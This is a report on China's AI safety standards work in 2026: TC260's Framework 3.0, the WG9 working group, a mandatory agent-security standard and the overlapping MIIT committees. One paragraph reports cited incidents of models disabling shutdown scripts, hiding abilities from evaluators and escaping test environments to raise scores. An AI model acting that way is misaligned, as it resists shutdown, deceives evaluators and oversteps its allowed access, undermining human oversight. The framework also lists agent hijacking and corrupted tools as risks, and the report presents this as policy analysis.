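TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. It drafted the text under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes, companies and specialist bodies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The specialist bodies included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre, so the regulator helped draft the text as well as guiding the work.

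The biggest change is the attention to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), agents have their own section on risks and an appendix on how to manage them. The section covers four kinds of failure:

1. An agent has too many permissions, or someone steals or fakes its identity.
2. It misunderstands the user's intention, or an attacker diverts it to another goal.
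3. A tool or plug-in that it calls has been hijacked or returns corrupted data.
4. Its memory leaks sensitive information or stores false information that affects later decisions.

Robots and other AI systems with physical bodies also have their own section. In an interview in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, attributes both additions to the fact that an agent's actions online can now have physical effects.

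TC260 also took account of recent incidents, citing reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores. In the preface, it warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of progress could escape human control. Preventing loss of control is now one of the framework's five principles.

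Version 3.0 puts more weight on matching safeguards to the level of risk, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). TC260 grades risk by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CNR the evaluation system combines company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's support centre, said regular professional testing was still lacking for polluted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails.

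Companies don't have to follow the framework, but Wen called it a yardstick that regulators can hold them to, which gives them a reason to comply. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC keeps its influence over AI policy through these yearly updates. CAC bodies helped write version 3.0, which supports that view.

### WG9 and Zhou Bowen

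TC260 invited organisations to join WG9 on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026). The committee then formally established the group at the Standards Week in Zhuhai, held from 31 March to 3 April.

According to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), WG9's tasks are to survey AI security standards and where they are heading, propose a framework for them, and develop them. It had 89 member organisations when SESEC reported on the meeting, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm Business Innovation. WG9's foreign membership is more varied than that of the full committee in 2016, when all four foreign companies were American. SESEC does not report that the foreign companies in WG9 have seats on the full committee.

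At its first meeting, WG9 discussed eight proposals for new projects and five standards under development. The subjects include large models in government, services that generate code, the detection of AI-generated content, and AI used by minors.

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, chairs the group. Zhou gave a talk on AI security and standardisation at the Zhuhai plenary. The laboratory hosted WG9's third full meeting of the year on 18 July, according to 每日新闻摘录.

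TC260's chair, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC, which writes and enforces regulations. Zhou runs a laboratory and has no such powers. As chair of WG9, Zhou can presumably influence which projects the group takes up and how it settles technical arguments, but there is no published account of the WG9 chair's powers.

Who decides depends on the type of document:

- **Practice guides and frameworks.** TC260 can issue these itself. On 29 July it published draft guides on AI browsers and on how agents interact, with comments due by 12 August, according to USITO (2026). That is two weeks, against a general minimum of 60 days for a national standard.
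- **Recommended standards.** WG9's members discuss a draft and vote on moving it to the next stage, before it goes to the full committee and then SAC.
- **Mandatory standards.** The CAC is the department behind both of WG9's mandatory projects, and the State Council or its delegate has the final say.

In July, for example, WG9's members voted on whether to seek comments on six guidance documents about AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services.

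### A mandatory standard for AI agents

The clearest example of this division of work is *Basic Requirements for the Security of Intelligent Agent Applications* (智能体应用安全基本要求). The CAC proposed it as a mandatory national standard, and WG9 discussed it in Zhuhai. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, leads the drafting with CESI and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, according to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (*People's Posts and Telecommunications News*, 2026).

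The draft that SESEC describes covers agents on phones, computers and wearable devices, as well as agents in the cloud, if they can call on system or local tools to carry out a user's request. Manufacturers, developers and operators would all have duties, from design to maintenance. The main requirements concern:

- the agent's identity;
- its use of system permissions and of tools;
- the data it collects and what it does with them;
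- human intervention in high-risk operations;
- protection of its inputs and outputs;
- logs and continuous monitoring;
- ways to block abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down in an emergency.

For example, a phone assistant that books a train ticket would need an identity that other systems can check and permission to read the owner's calendar. The rules on tools would govern its contact with the booking service, and the rules on data would limit the personal details it passes on. If the final standard treats payments as high-risk, the owner would have to be able to step in before the assistant paid. The operator would keep a record of each step and be able to stop the assistant partway through.

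Some participants objected to making the standard mandatory. According to SESEC, they argued that the definition of an agent was unclear and the technology immature, and that binding rules this early could hold back innovation. The definition matters because companies may not sell products that fail a mandatory standard, so they must know whether their products count as agents.

In May 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, partly answered this question by defining an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. Zhao Jingwu's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026) quotes the definition. The definition does not quite match the scope of the draft, which depends on whether an application can use tools. For instance, a simple voice assistant that sets an alarm uses a tool on the phone,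 but may have no memory and make few decisions. The final text will need a test to settle such cases.

On timing, the *People's Posts and Telecommunications News* argued that agents already pose practical threats, such as leaked information and misused tools, and that the standard would leave reasonable room for innovation. The newspaper is hardly neutral, since its report credits China Mobile's technical work at length. It also said the standard is for products and services offered to the public. This suggests that a company's internal agents would fall outside it, which may reassure some critics.

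Zhao, a legal scholar writing in *Legal Daily* in December 2026, accepted that the industry's technology, business models and division of labour were still unsettled. But Zhao warned that agents can search for weaknesses and write phishing emails without tiring, while defenders still rely on people. This is a good argument for having some binding rules now, but a weaker one for fixing detailed technical methods, which could soon be out of date.

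At their meeting on 18 July, WG9 members reviewed progress on the standard and discussed the next stage of drafting. By 28 July SAC had formally issued the project plan, numbered 20263116-Q-252, and put the CAC in charge of the standard. The standard is not yet in force, and there is no sign of a public comment draft as of early December 2026.

WG9 is also working on a mandatory standard for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. The standard would have basic and enhanced levels. Members have debated over-reliance on AI, the protection of children and users' control over what a chatbot remembers. The CAC issued its final measures on these services in April 2026, so the drafters have to revise the standard to match. WG9's leaders told SESEC they expected the standard to be approved for publication in April 2027.

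### The MIIT-led committees

MIIT leads two other committees that write AI standards. TC28, the information technology committee, has an AI subcommittee called SC42. MIIT/TC1, set up in December 2024, is the ministry's own AI committee.

| | TC260 | TC28 | MIIT/TC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Wang Jingtao of the CAC | Xiong Jijun of MIIT | An expert, under the founding plan; name not found |
| Group for AI | WG9, chaired by Zhou Bowen | SC42 | The whole committee |
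| Secretariat | CESI | CESI | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| AI remit | Security | Basic technology, products, risk, trustworthiness and governance | Models, data, hardware, software, operation and safety |
| Type of standard | National | National and some sector standards | Industry |

A government official chairs both TC260 and TC28, but MIIT's founding plan for MIIT/TC1, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, called for an authoritative expert as chair and for vice-chairs from research institutions. The chair's role in that plan is closer to Zhou's at WG9 than to Wang's at TC260. MIIT/TC1's 41 members include people from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024).

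SC42 has the broadest technical scope. It follows the international AI committee of the same number, and its 12 working group meetings in December 2025 covered subjects from chips to humanoid robots, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). TC260 has no comparable role in setting benchmarks for chips or grading the intelligence of televisions.

The committees' work overlaps on safety, however. SC42 developed three standards on large models, GB/T 45288.1 to 45288.3, partly to support the same generative AI measures that TC260's security requirements support. A provider can therefore face one set of recommended tests for security and another for performance, safety and quality of service. SC42 also has a published standard on managing AI risk, and in December 2025 its members discussed a proposal, led by Alibaba Cloud, for another on generative AI.

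Standards work overlaps most on agents. In December 2025, SC42 was developing nine guidance documents on them, including parts on identity and on calling tools, which TC260's mandatory standard also covers. SC42 planned to try its documents out in practice first, and experts there said the documents might later become recommended or even mandatory standards, but the CAC went straight to a mandatory standard.

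MIIT plans its own industry standards in the same area. They cover AI safety governance, agent interfaces and the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools, according to *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (DoNews, 2026). DoNews does not say which committee would draft them, but safety governance is within MIIT/TC1's remit.

Several arrangements could help keep the work consistent across committees. MIIT and the CAC's party counterpart were among the bodies behind the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the main guiding document for SC42. A national coordination group is supposed to settle the content of AI standards and who is responsible for them. CESI runs the secretariats of TC260, TC28 and SC42, so its staff should notice a duplicate project early. Some companies also take part in more than one group.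 SESEC's list of TC28 members includes Microsoft (China), which is also in WG9, and You Fang of Huawei, who also sits on MIIT/TC1.

None of this gives TC260 and the MIIT-led committees authority over each other. But if the agent standard comes into force and an SC42 guidance document contradicts it on how an agent may call a tool, companies will have to follow the agent standard because it is mandatory.
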